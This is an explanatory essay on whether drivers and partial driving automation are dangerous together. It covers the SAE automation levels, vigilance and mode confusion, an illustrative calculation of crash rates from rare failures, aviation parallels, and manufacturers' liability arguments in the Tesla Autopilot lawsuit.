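# Drivers and driving automation as a joint system: whether the pair is dangerous

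## How the driving task is shared and why the pair is analysed together

Driving automation is equipment that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both, for long stretches. In nearly all cars that have it, a person still sits behind the wheel and has to step in when the equipment reaches its limits. The driver and the car therefore share the driving, and a crash can happen because either makes a mistake or because each leaves the same part of the driving to the other.

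Researchers often treat the driver and the automation as a joint system and ask how safe the two are together. Some argue that the pair is dangerous because engineers design the automation on the assumption that the driver will always be watching, while drivers come to rely on it to cope with every situation. Judging that claim requires a clear account of which tasks each performs, and one short calculation.

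The technical name for the job is the dynamic driving task. Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues list its parts in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*: detecting and recognising objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, controlling speed and direction, and making the car conspicuous to others. They count choosing a route as a separate kind of planning, outside the task.

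### Who does what at each level

Most engineers and regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, to describe how this task is shared. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out its six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or acts for a moment | Drives |
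| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and intervenes as needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, in set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, in set conditions, with no need of a human backup | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives in all conditions | Rides |

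The division that matters for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. In its chart, PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, describes a person using Level 2 features as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 upwards, the person is not driving while the features are on. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, you drive and monitor at Level 2, while at Level 3 the system drives and you must be available to take over.

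A level describes the feature in use at a given moment. The same car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later in a side street.

SAE's definition of driving automation excludes some well-known safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent, whether a person or the automation is driving. SAE excludes it because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Cars at any level may have it, which complicates comparisons of crash rates, because the good record of a car with Level 2 steering may be due to its emergency braking.

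BMW's Highway Assistant is a good example of Level 2, or partial, automation as sold in late 2026. According to BMW Blog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), drivers may take their hands off the wheel indefinitely at up to 130 km/h, and can confirm a lane change that the car suggests by glancing at the mirror. They must still monitor traffic at all times, and are still legally driving. Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have the same responsibilities, despite the system's name. According to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, the driver must take control in a dangerous situation even if the car shows no sign of a problem.

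At Level 2, the driver is responsible for more of the driving task than it seems from the seat. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reproduces SAE's wording, under which the driver does whatever part of the task the automation does not, supervises the automation, decides when it is appropriate to switch it on or off, and performs the entire task immediately whenever needed. Canellas and Haga, who come from research on automation in aviation and the military, call this "leftover allocation", meaning that engineers automate what the technology permits and assume that a human will do the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already criticised this habit in 1983.

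**Level 3**, or conditional automation, lets the driver look away from the road. The car drives itself within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. When it is about to leave that domain, or can no longer handle the driving, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The domain can be very small. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on specific sections of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

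Even at Level 3, a car may fail without first issuing a takeover request. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes rare situations, such as a mechanical fault, in which the driver must take over even if the car issues no request. The explainer contrasts this with Level 4, where the car has to handle such situations without a human. A person in a Level 3 car may therefore read a message but should not sleep.

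Level 3 systems are harder to find than they were a year earlier. BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series. The option cost around €6,000 and worked only on approved stretches of highway at up to 60 km/h. Joachim Post, BMW's development chief, said too few customers bought it. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS for similar reasons and plans a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h, but has not named a date.

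The best current example is in China, where the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*: a Changan sedan that may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox sedan that may do so at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Su Guobin, a Beijing official, said in July 2026 that the Arcfox Alpha S had reached commercial deployment (观点新媒体, *北京上半年L2渗透率达77.5% L3量产车型落地 生态港签约53家*, 2026), though that does not necessarily mean private buyers can buy one. Faster systems are on trial. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

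For now, the usual kind of driving automation needs constant supervision. Post expects advanced Level 2 systems to become the norm in the mass market. They already are in China, where the ministry put their penetration in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### The driver whom the design assumes

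SAE defines its levels by roles, and a role is what the design expects of a person, regardless of what that person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

This is a sensible way to write a taxonomy, since nobody could classify a car whose level changed each time its driver looked at a phone. But it means that each level assumes a driver who behaves as the design requires for safety. The assumed driver of a Level 2 car watches without a break and reacts at once. The assumed driver of a Level 3 car may look away, but notices a takeover request and can act on it in time. The level does not show whether real people behave like this. Canellas and Haga note that under SAE's rules levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer intended.

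Researchers have named the main ways real drivers differ from the assumed one. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare events the longer they keep watch. Overreliance means trusting the automation in situations it cannot handle. Mode confusion means being wrong about which functions are active and who is responsible for what, as when a driver believes the car is still steering itself after automated steering has switched off. All three do the most harm in a silent failure, when the automation fails without warning the driver.

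City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in China's Jiangxi province in October 2025. A Changan Qiyuan A07 was travelling on an expressway with its driving assistance on when it hit a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, killing a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named the driver's overreliance and distraction as the primary causes. That may be right as a finding about duty, but it leaves out the car's failure. Either an attentive driver or a car that detected the trailer would probably have prevented the crash.

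Designers have several ways to reduce the mismatch between the driver they assume and the real one. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, usually from gaze, head position or hands. The human-machine interface is the set of displays, sounds, vibrations and controls through which the driver and car exchange information and influence each other; BMW's mirror glance is part of one. Designers can also choose how to divide control. Under traded control, the driver and automation take turns controlling the car. Under shared control, both act on the steering or pedals at the same time, so the driver can feel the automation's steering through the wheel and the automation can sense the driver's.

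SAE's scale covers little of this, and critics fault it for that. Canellas and Haga object that the names of the levels describe only what the automation can do, and that the scale divides tasks between the driver and the automation without addressing how the two should work together. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels in practice. They found a mismatch between the taxonomy and its audience, both in its clarity and in its coverage of the topics they need. They also concluded that proposing a clearly better scheme would not be easy. The levels are still the best shorthand for who is meant to do what, but they are not evidence that either the driver or the automation can do it.

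### Why driver and automation count as one system

The idea of studying person and machine as a unit goes back to *Cognitive systems engineering*, a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods (reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). They rejected the habit of taking a man-machine system apart as if it were a mechanism. They proposed the concept of a cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person fits that definition, and so does a person together with a machine, which is called a joint cognitive system.

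Hollnagel and Woods base their argument on two models. The operator has a model of the machine, made up of beliefs about what it can do and will do next. The machine's design contains an image of the operator, made up of the designer's assumptions about what that person will see and do. Hollnagel and Woods asked designers to recognise this image and match it to how users really think, as well as fitting the controls to users' hands and eyes. In a Level 2 car, the image is of a driver who never stops watching. If the actual driver has come to expect, after months of smooth motorway trips, that nothing will happen, both the driver's model of the car and the car's image of the driver are wrong, but an engineer who inspects only the car will find it working as intended.

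An older approach treated the person and the machine separately and gave each the tasks it did better. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, trace it to a 1951 list by Paul Fitts and others, which described machines as better at responding quickly and repeating tasks without tiring, and people as better at judgement and improvisation. Later researchers objected that such a list is static and ignores context. For example, when a machine takes over the steering because it holds a lane more steadily, the person is no longer doing the job for which their skills were compared with the machine's. They now have to watch the machine steer, a task that was not in the original division.

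Automation changes how drivers behave. *Hands and Feet Free Driving*, by Banks and Stanton, cites a 1999 study of an automated highway system in which half of the drivers failed to regain control after a malfunction because they believed the system would intervene. The study is too old, and the system too unlike a present-day car, for the 50 percent figure to apply today. But the drivers' reason for not acting is still relevant, and it would make no sense in a car without automation.

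The other finding comes from a simulator experiment that Merat and Louw describe. Drivers made two trips, and in each the automation failed silently. On one trip, meant to resemble Level 2, they had to keep reading words on roadside message signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other, meant to resemble Level 3, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. After the failure on the second kind of trip they took longer to resume control and left their lane significantly more often. The same people met the same kind of failure, and the outcome depended on what the arrangement had let them do beforehand. (The comparison is a little hard on Level 3, where a silent failure is supposed to be rare.)

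The driver also affects how well the automation performs. At Level 2, the driver decides where to switch the system on. A driver who uses a motorway system on winding country roads will see it fail far more often than its makers did in testing, even though the software is the same.

A manufacturer cannot find out how safe the pair is by testing the automation and the drivers separately and combining the results. A test of the automation shows how often it fails on the roads the testers picked. A laboratory test of drivers has to produce failures every few minutes to finish in an afternoon, so the drivers have good reason to expect them. Safety on the road depends on how often a driver who has seen no failure for months will catch the next one, and neither test measures that.

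### The arithmetic of rare failures

A simple formula brings the two halves together. Suppose the automation meets a situation it cannot handle at a rate r, so many times per kilometre, and the driver fails to catch it with probability p. Crashes from this cause then occur at the rate

crashes per kilometre = r × p.

The value of p depends on r, because drivers relax as failures become rare. Halving r would halve the crashes only if p were a fixed trait of drivers. Better automation encourages drivers to leave functions to it for long periods. According to Merat and Louw, people who do this tend to monitor the system less, lose track of it and its surroundings, grow drowsy, and eventually lose the skill to perform the function.

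Making the automation more reliable can lead to more crashes if the driver grows used to it working and misses more of its failures. In a hypothetical car, the automation fails once every 10,000 km and the driver misses 1 failure in 1,000, so the pair crashes once every 10 million km. If the automation becomes ten times more reliable, failing once every 100,000 km, but the driver now misses 1 failure in 50, the pair crashes once every 5 million km, twice as often as before.

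The general condition follows by comparing the two products. Write r₁ and p₁ for the old car and its driver, and r₂ and p₂ for the new. The new pair is safer when r₂ × p₂ is less than r₁ × p₁, which is the same as

p₂ / p₁ < r₁ / r₂.

The pair improves only if p rises by a smaller factor than r falls. In the example, r fell by a factor of 10 but p rose by a factor of 20. If the driver of the better car had missed 1 failure in 100, the two changes would have cancelled out.

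There is a limit to how bad this can get, because p cannot exceed 1, the point at which the driver misses everything. The invented example reaches that limit if p keeps rising twentyfold for every tenfold fall in r.

| Automation fails once every | Driver misses | One crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million km |
| 100,000 km | 1 in 50 | 5 million km |
| about 2 million km | all | about 2 million km |
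| 10 million km | all | 10 million km |

The pair crashes most often when the automation is about 200 times better than at the start, at about five times the starting rate. Beyond that point, each improvement in the automation makes the pair safer, because the driver has stopped contributing. When the automation is a thousand times better, the crash rate is back where it started. If p really behaves like this, the danger lies in a middle range, where the automation is good enough that drivers stop watching but not yet good enough to do without them. If p rose more gently, the increase in crashes would be smaller, and if p always rose by a smaller factor than r fell, there would be no increase. Finding out which of these is true requires observing real drivers, because the formula doesn't determine how p changes.

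The product r × p also leaves out the crashes that the automation prevents by keeping the car in its lane while the driver is tired or distracted, because it counts only crashes that begin with a failure of the automation. A pair could therefore have a high r × p and still crash less than the same person driving alone. Some missed failures also end harmlessly, because the road is empty or the emergency brakes act when the driver does not. And p depends on more than r. The length of the trip affects it, and the displays and the monitoring system might too, so designers can work on those even if they can do nothing about how rare failures are.

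Much of the disagreement about these cars is about how p behaves and who is responsible for it. Those who call the pairing unsafe argue that people cannot keep watching a machine that almost never fails, so a design that relies on them to do so is defective. Those who hold the driver responsible reply that the driver has been told to watch and is able to, and that the systems help an attentive driver avoid crashes. Others think engineers can make the cooperation safe by designing the car around the attention that real drivers have.

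## The case that driver and automation are dangerous together

The argument that people are poor supervisors of reliable machines came from the control rooms of industrial plants, before cars could steer themselves. In its classic statement, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to an operator's job when engineers automate as much of a plant as they can. Those who think partial automation in cars is unsafe still build on her answer.

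### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for doing them. The main ones are checking that the automatic equipment works and taking over when it doesn't.

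Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that a once-experienced operator who now only monitors may have become an inexperienced one. When a takeover is necessary, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

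Taking over also requires knowledge of the process. An operator in control keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings, and this picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has to do so without that picture.

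Monitoring automation is no easier. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can signal problems, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators log their readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

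She thought it a more serious difficulty that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Two of Bainbridge's other points matter a great deal for cars. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault becomes too large to correct. She also gave the human no role in handling failures that unfold within a few seconds. She held that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Her rule would forbid any Level 2 car design that depends on the driver to catch a dangerous failure in a second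 or two.

Her "final irony" concerns training: the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Bainbridge was reviewing other people's research on plants and aircraft, and not all of it carries over to driving. A driver has some advantages over a plant operator. The driver can see the road and take in a traffic situation far faster than an operator can learn the state of a chemical process. Most drivers still steer for themselves on part of a trip, which should slow the loss of skill. A road also offers more to look at than a steady dial, so the half-hour figure may be wrong for cars. Her point about fast failures carries over best, because drivers have so little time to react.

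### Most dangerous when it nearly always works

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the same material to argue that some degrees of automation are worse than others. He said the automation of his day had an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

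One of his cases is an example of the hidden fault Bainbridge had warned of. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The crew could have seen the control wheel turn as the autopilot compensated, but nobody remarked on it.

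Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The officer would probably have said that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered why. Norman concluded that the fault was missing feedback, not automation as such. His argument therefore gives little support to taking partial automation off the road altogether, since engineers can add feedback, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do it without irritating the crew.

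Norman was harsher about cars. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, Norman (2005) complained that automation takes over when driving is easy and gives up, usually without warning, when it gets hard. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) repeated his earlier claim that automation is "most dangerous when it was mostly there". Drivers expect the automation to work, and for hundreds or thousands of hours it does, so their trust is reasonable. When it fails, they have to realise that it has failed, work out what is wrong and decide what to do, all without preparation. The rarity of failures thus gave Norman a reason to expect a dangerous middle range between manual driving and full automation, but he did not measure it.

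In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) made the argument specifically about the cars then coming onto the market. In his note on that paper, Norman treated time as the central problem. A car at 60 mph covers roughly 90 feet (about 30 metres) each second. Norman wrote that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice and understand an anomaly, by which time the car has gone some 900 feet. The driver may have only a fraction of a second. Ten seconds is surely an overestimate for the simplest cases, since someone already looking at a stopped car brakes much sooner. But even a third of that time would be too long for many failures on a motorway.

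In 2014 Norman expected automation to reduce accidents and injuries overall, but feared that the remaining crashes would tend to be big ones involving many vehicles. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, worries that partial automation will enable risky behaviour and distraction, but says it can also improve safety.

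Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering and computing at George Mason University, said drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel will probably stop thinking about driving too, according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. She was speaking in March 2026, the day before a federal hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. She thought the crashes highlighted the dangers of partial automation that lets people disengage. At the hearing, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, called such systems convenience features more than safety features.

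Norman argues that drivers stop paying attention because they come to trust the car, which takes time. If Cummings is right, drivers of a hands-free car could stop even on the first trip. Ford disagrees. In The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, the company says that a camera tracks the driver's eyes and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but Cummings doubts that they will.

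### What the design assumes about the driver

A car with partial automation is safe only if its driver does several things, most of which sound easy. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) drew on forty years of research in cockpits and cars to explain why people fail to do them. The table lists each assumption about the driver and the tendency that undermines it.

| The design assumes that the driver | What defeats the assumption | How it happens |
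|---|---|---|
| watches the road continuously | Vigilance decrement | Nothing happens that rewards watching, so the mind wanders and drowsiness sets in |
| knows the system's limits | Generalising from success | The driver sees the car handle hundreds of situations and seldom meets one that it cannot handle |
| knows which mode is on | Mode confusion | Functions start, stand by or drop out under rules that few drivers remember, sometimes with only a subtle sign |
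| notices a failure in time | Overreliance | The driver expects the car to respond and waits for it to do so |
| reacts correctly | Surprise and lack of practice | Attention narrows, and choosing between several responses takes longer than making a single expected one |
| heeds warnings | False alarms, and reliance on real ones | False alarms teach the driver to ignore warnings, and dependable alarms teach the driver to wait for them |
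| reads the manual | Learning by use | People skip long manuals or forget them, and those who borrow or rent a car may never open one |

The limits are harder to learn than the table suggests, because a car can reach one in traffic that looks ordinary. Casner and Hutchins describe a car on adaptive cruise control, following another that suddenly swerves around a stopped vehicle. The system needs time to detect the stopped vehicle and will probably not handle the situation. The driver has just watched it follow traffic without trouble, perhaps for an hour. Other limits come from the equipment, as when mud covers the radar or a child puts a sticker over a sensor in the bumper. Even the engineers don't know some of the limits, because the software relies on trained networks, and nobody can establish how these behave in a given situation without testing them in it. No driver could therefore know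 every limit, however carefully they read the manual.

Many drivers don't read the manual. Michael Graham, the safety board's vice chair, complained at the March hearing that some systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles and that carmakers disclose this only in the manual. Drivers can't learn much from a system's name either. Casner and Hutchins point out that a "lane-keeping" system may steer continuously, push the car back when it drifts out of its lane, or only sound a warning.

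Mode confusion can affect even drivers who are trying to pay attention. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, filmed twelve people driving a Tesla Model S on English public roads for about 40 minutes each. One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road, and kept both hands hovering beside the wheel. A slight touch on the wheel switched Autopilot off, but the driver did not notice and kept hovering while nobody steered, then took hold of the wheel, saying "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". Another driver, who seemed to be watching the road, missed a displayed instruction to hold the wheel and noticed it only when a tone sounded 15 seconds later. Both episodes involved an early version of Autopilot, with a safety driver in the passenger seat, so they illustrate how mode confusion happens but are weak evidence of how often it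 happens today. They also show that two of the assumptions conflict, because a driver who watches the road continuously is not looking at the display that shows which mode is on.

Warnings have a similar drawback. Casner and Hutchins describe an airline crew in 1988 who chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The system meant to warn them of that mistake wasn't working, and 14 people died. Pilots had come to use such systems as their main way of monitoring a flight, though the designers had meant them as a backup. A car that beeps whenever its driver needs to act may produce the same habit, leaving the driver least likely to catch a failure that triggers no beep.

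### Why designers keep making these assumptions

If psychologists have known all this since 1983, it is fair to ask why engineers still build cars that depend on the driver's vigilance.

*A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) collected the views of twelve specialists, interviewed in 2015, on how people and automated cars interact. One of them, Marieke Martens, did not believe in Level 2 for the public because drivers cannot pay attention to both the road and the automation for long periods. She thought it suitable for expert drivers and technicians assessing the automation. These people know the system's limits and spend their working day looking for failures. They are close to the kind of driver the system was designed for, so a manufacturer that relies on their experience in testing will conclude that supervision works.

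Engineers also develop the functions one at a time. On a visit to a carmaker's research laboratory in Japan, Norman realised that its cruise control, lane control and other functions, once combined, would train drivers to be inattentive. He reports that the research team was surprised, because they had never put the parts together in that way. He says feedback is missing for a similar reason, because a designer's task is finished when the device does what the client asked for, and the device works just as well without showing what it is doing.

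Describing cars by levels of automation encourages this. Norman objected in 2014 that the levels put the machine first and leave people to "pick up the remnants". Canellas and Haga make much the same complaint about leftover allocation. Norman quoted a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which called such taxonomies counterproductive because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator.

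Holding the driver liable weakens the pressure to change the design. When the driver is responsible for whatever happens, an investigator can attribute a crash to the driver's inattention, as the Jiangxi investigation did, and put less of the blame on the design. Jan Andersson, another of the twelve specialists, asked who would want to use automation while remaining liable at all times for a system they partly cannot control. Millions of people use it on those terms, perhaps because they have never needed to think about the question.

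Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, however. The Wall Street Journal saw confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, when the company was developing BlueCruise. Ford's research had found that some drivers did not understand certain features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings to retake control. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and messages before launch, and that its research since then has found no sign of confusion. So Ford knew that real drivers differed from the ones it was designing for, and judged that better displays would solve the problem, which the critics think was a mistake.

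### Pilots and autopilots

The obvious objection is that airline pilots supervise automation every day and rarely crash. If people were as bad at supervising it as Bainbridge and Norman say, flying would be dangerous.

The first reply is that drivers have much less time than pilots. An airliner at cruising height is about six miles up, so its crew may have several minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver on a motorway has a second or two. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman described in 1989, a captain pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise this and correct the situation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The study did not involve automation, but it shows how slowly a trained person can notice that whoever is flying has stopped doing it properly.

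Pilots also have far more training than drivers. Many practise emergencies in high-quality simulators every six months, whereas most drivers take one test and never train again. Pilots work in crews, so a second pilot can notice and point out what the first has missed, but a driver alone in a car has nobody to do this. Norman found that autopilots lacked this kind of feedback. The aviation industry has worked to improve this monitoring, for example by renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and teaching techniques for the job.

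Even with these advantages, pilots still lose track of their automation. Neville Stanton, in the interviews by Kyriakidis and colleagues, cited Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected without making the problem clear. The pilots' inputs then put the aircraft into a stall from which it did not recover. (Aviation stories need checking, though. Casner, Hutchins and Norman wrote in 2016 that the automation had flown an Airbus into trees in 1988 after a struggle with its crew. Norman later published a correction, accepting that the captain had deliberately flown too low and slow.)

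Casner and Hutchins reply that this objection has the history backwards. By their account, the number of US airline crashes levelled off in the late 1960s, and the crash rate did not change as advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and spread to about half the fleet by 1996. The rate fell to its present low only around 2000, after airlines had begun to teach pilots how automation works and how it affects their attention. If they are right, aviation is safe because the industry trained pilots to supervise automation instead of assuming they would do it well.

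The evidence for this is thin, because one series of annual crash figures cannot separate the effect of training from that of everything else airlines changed in those years. Norman wrote in 1989 that accident rates were falling as automation spread and that most people credited the automation. Under both accounts, though, today's safety record is that of pilots who have training, colleagues and time, so it is weak evidence about drivers who have none of these.

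### What the critics would do instead

Casner and Hutchins draw the mildest conclusion. They want drivers to learn what each function does, how it fails and how using it will affect their attention, and they propose minimum standards for teaching this. They admit that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention has no history of success. Training also does not give drivers more time to respond.

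Martens would withhold Level 2 from ordinary drivers until it is reliable enough to be "Level 3 ready", meaning that the car could already drive without constant supervision. Her standard would keep cars in the dangerous middle range of reliability away from the public. In the meantime, drivers would lose whatever protection the systems give, and the size of that loss depends on crash rates.

Stanton would reverse the roles. He distinguishes foreground automation, which takes over the driving, from background automation, which lets the person drive and intervenes only in trouble. Anti-lock brakes, electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking are all background automation. This arrangement keeps the person busy driving and leaves the monitoring to a machine, which doesn't get bored. If the automation fails, the driver is already in control. A crash then usually requires both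 a mistake by the driver and a failure of the automation to catch it. Improvements to the automation also give the driver less reason to stop watching than they would if it were doing the driving, though people can still come to rely on it, as the crew with the faulty flap warning did.

Norman also wants the machine to have the secondary role, but he divides the work differently. The person decides where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, while the car does the precise steering and braking. He expects these decisions to keep the driver involved. They might not on a motorway, where a driver may have nothing to decide for half an hour but still needs to notice a stopped lorry. Stanton's version avoids this problem, but gives up most of the convenience people pay for.

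The remaining option is to go directly to Level 5. Andersson thought this would be safest because it would avoid most of the human problems of Levels 2 to 4, though he expected carmakers to proceed gradually. Nick Reed, another of the twelve, argued that a Level 3 car that can cope safely when its driver ignores a takeover request hardly needs the driver, so full automation must be close. Norman also calls full automation the solution.

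This option is more realistic than it was in 2015, when several of the specialists expected driverless vehicles only in separate lanes or at low speeds. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities. But the Associated Press reported in March 2026 that nobody in the United States could yet buy a fully autonomous car. Casner and Hutchins say that the partly automated cars already sold will not become driverless, because driverless cars use different technology. The average car on the road was about 11 years old when they wrote, so even if carmakers stopped selling partial automation now, many drivers would still be supervising it in the late 2030s.

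## The case that the driver remains responsible and the systems help

Carmakers reply that Level 2 automation assists someone who is still driving. The driver agrees to watch the road, and the system makes the trip steadier and less tiring. A driver who looks away breaks that agreement and is to blame for any crash that results, as in any other car.

Tesla made this case at length in a Florida lawsuit over an April 2019 crash. George McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and ran a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h). His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were on foot. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33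 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Tesla (2025) then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, in a motion that covers most of the manufacturers' case.

### What the manufacturers say

Before McGee could use Autosteer, the steering function, he had to enable it on the touchscreen while parked and accept its limitations. Each time he switched it on, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. Tesla says the car gave one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. McGee testified that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on, and that he knew before the crash that it was up to him to react to stop signs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

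Ford asks the same of BlueCruise users. An article by Mixon, a BlueCruise manager at Ford, carries a notice that the system does not replace the driver's attention, judgment or "need to control the vehicle". Ford says drivers first see a reminder to stay alert when they switch BlueCruise on. If the car can no longer read worn lane markings, it displays "RESUME CONTROL" and sounds a tone.

These messages are good evidence that drivers know who is responsible, but weaker evidence that they know what the car can do. McGee had accepted the job of supervising the car, but he also testified that he expected a car on Autopilot to stop for a parked vehicle. The two sides disputed what he had really expected, but if his testimony was accurate, he misjudged what he had to supervise. By the court's account, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, then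 gave no further alert for over a minute, until Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact.

The driver has to keep watching the road but gets help with the most tedious part of the work. Cruise control keeps a safe distance and lane centring steadies the steering, and neither gets tired. McGee chose his Tesla because he thought it would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. James (2025) reports Ford's claim that BlueCruise helps people arrive "more refreshed". The claim is advertising, but it's plausible that a car which holds its lane when the driver is tired will prevent some crashes. Manufacturers also publish crash statistics in support, but their value depends on which cars are chosen for comparison. The systems make driving less tiring by giving the driver less to do, which is also why Bainbridge and Norman expect people to stop watching, so a driver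 may be less attentive after two hours on a motorway despite being less tired.

Tesla concedes that a safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers", but says the same is true of virtually every safety feature since the seat belt. It argues that if courts made manufacturers pay whenever a reckless driver misused such a feature, manufacturers would stop offering them and careful drivers would lose the protection. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that manufacturers do not insure the public against every injury and need not build foolproof products.

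This argument depends on how many drivers take more risks because of the system and how much it helps the rest. The seat belt is poor evidence about either. It does none of the driving, so it gives a driver little reason to stop watching the road. Even if a system saves lives overall, a modest change to it might save more.

People also used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot. In a statement to NPR (2025), Tesla blamed a distracted driver, "like so many unfortunate accidents since cell phones were invented". Two of the plaintiffs' own experts partly supported this view. Alan Moore accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed in the same way without Autopilot, and other drivers have run that stop sign without it. Missy Cummings, the professor who criticised hands-free systems, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have had his phone in his hand in a car without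 Autopilot.

That weakens the case against Autopilot in this crash. But showing that automation leaves distraction unchanged would require comparing how often drivers look away with the system on and off.

Marquette University Law School claims, in an analysis of the case, that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver. This pattern would look the same whether the driver or the design deserved the blame. An attentive driver usually corrects the automation's mistakes, so the fatal mistakes will mostly be those that coincide with a distracted driver. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that drivers cause the crashes, though manufacturers can read it that way.

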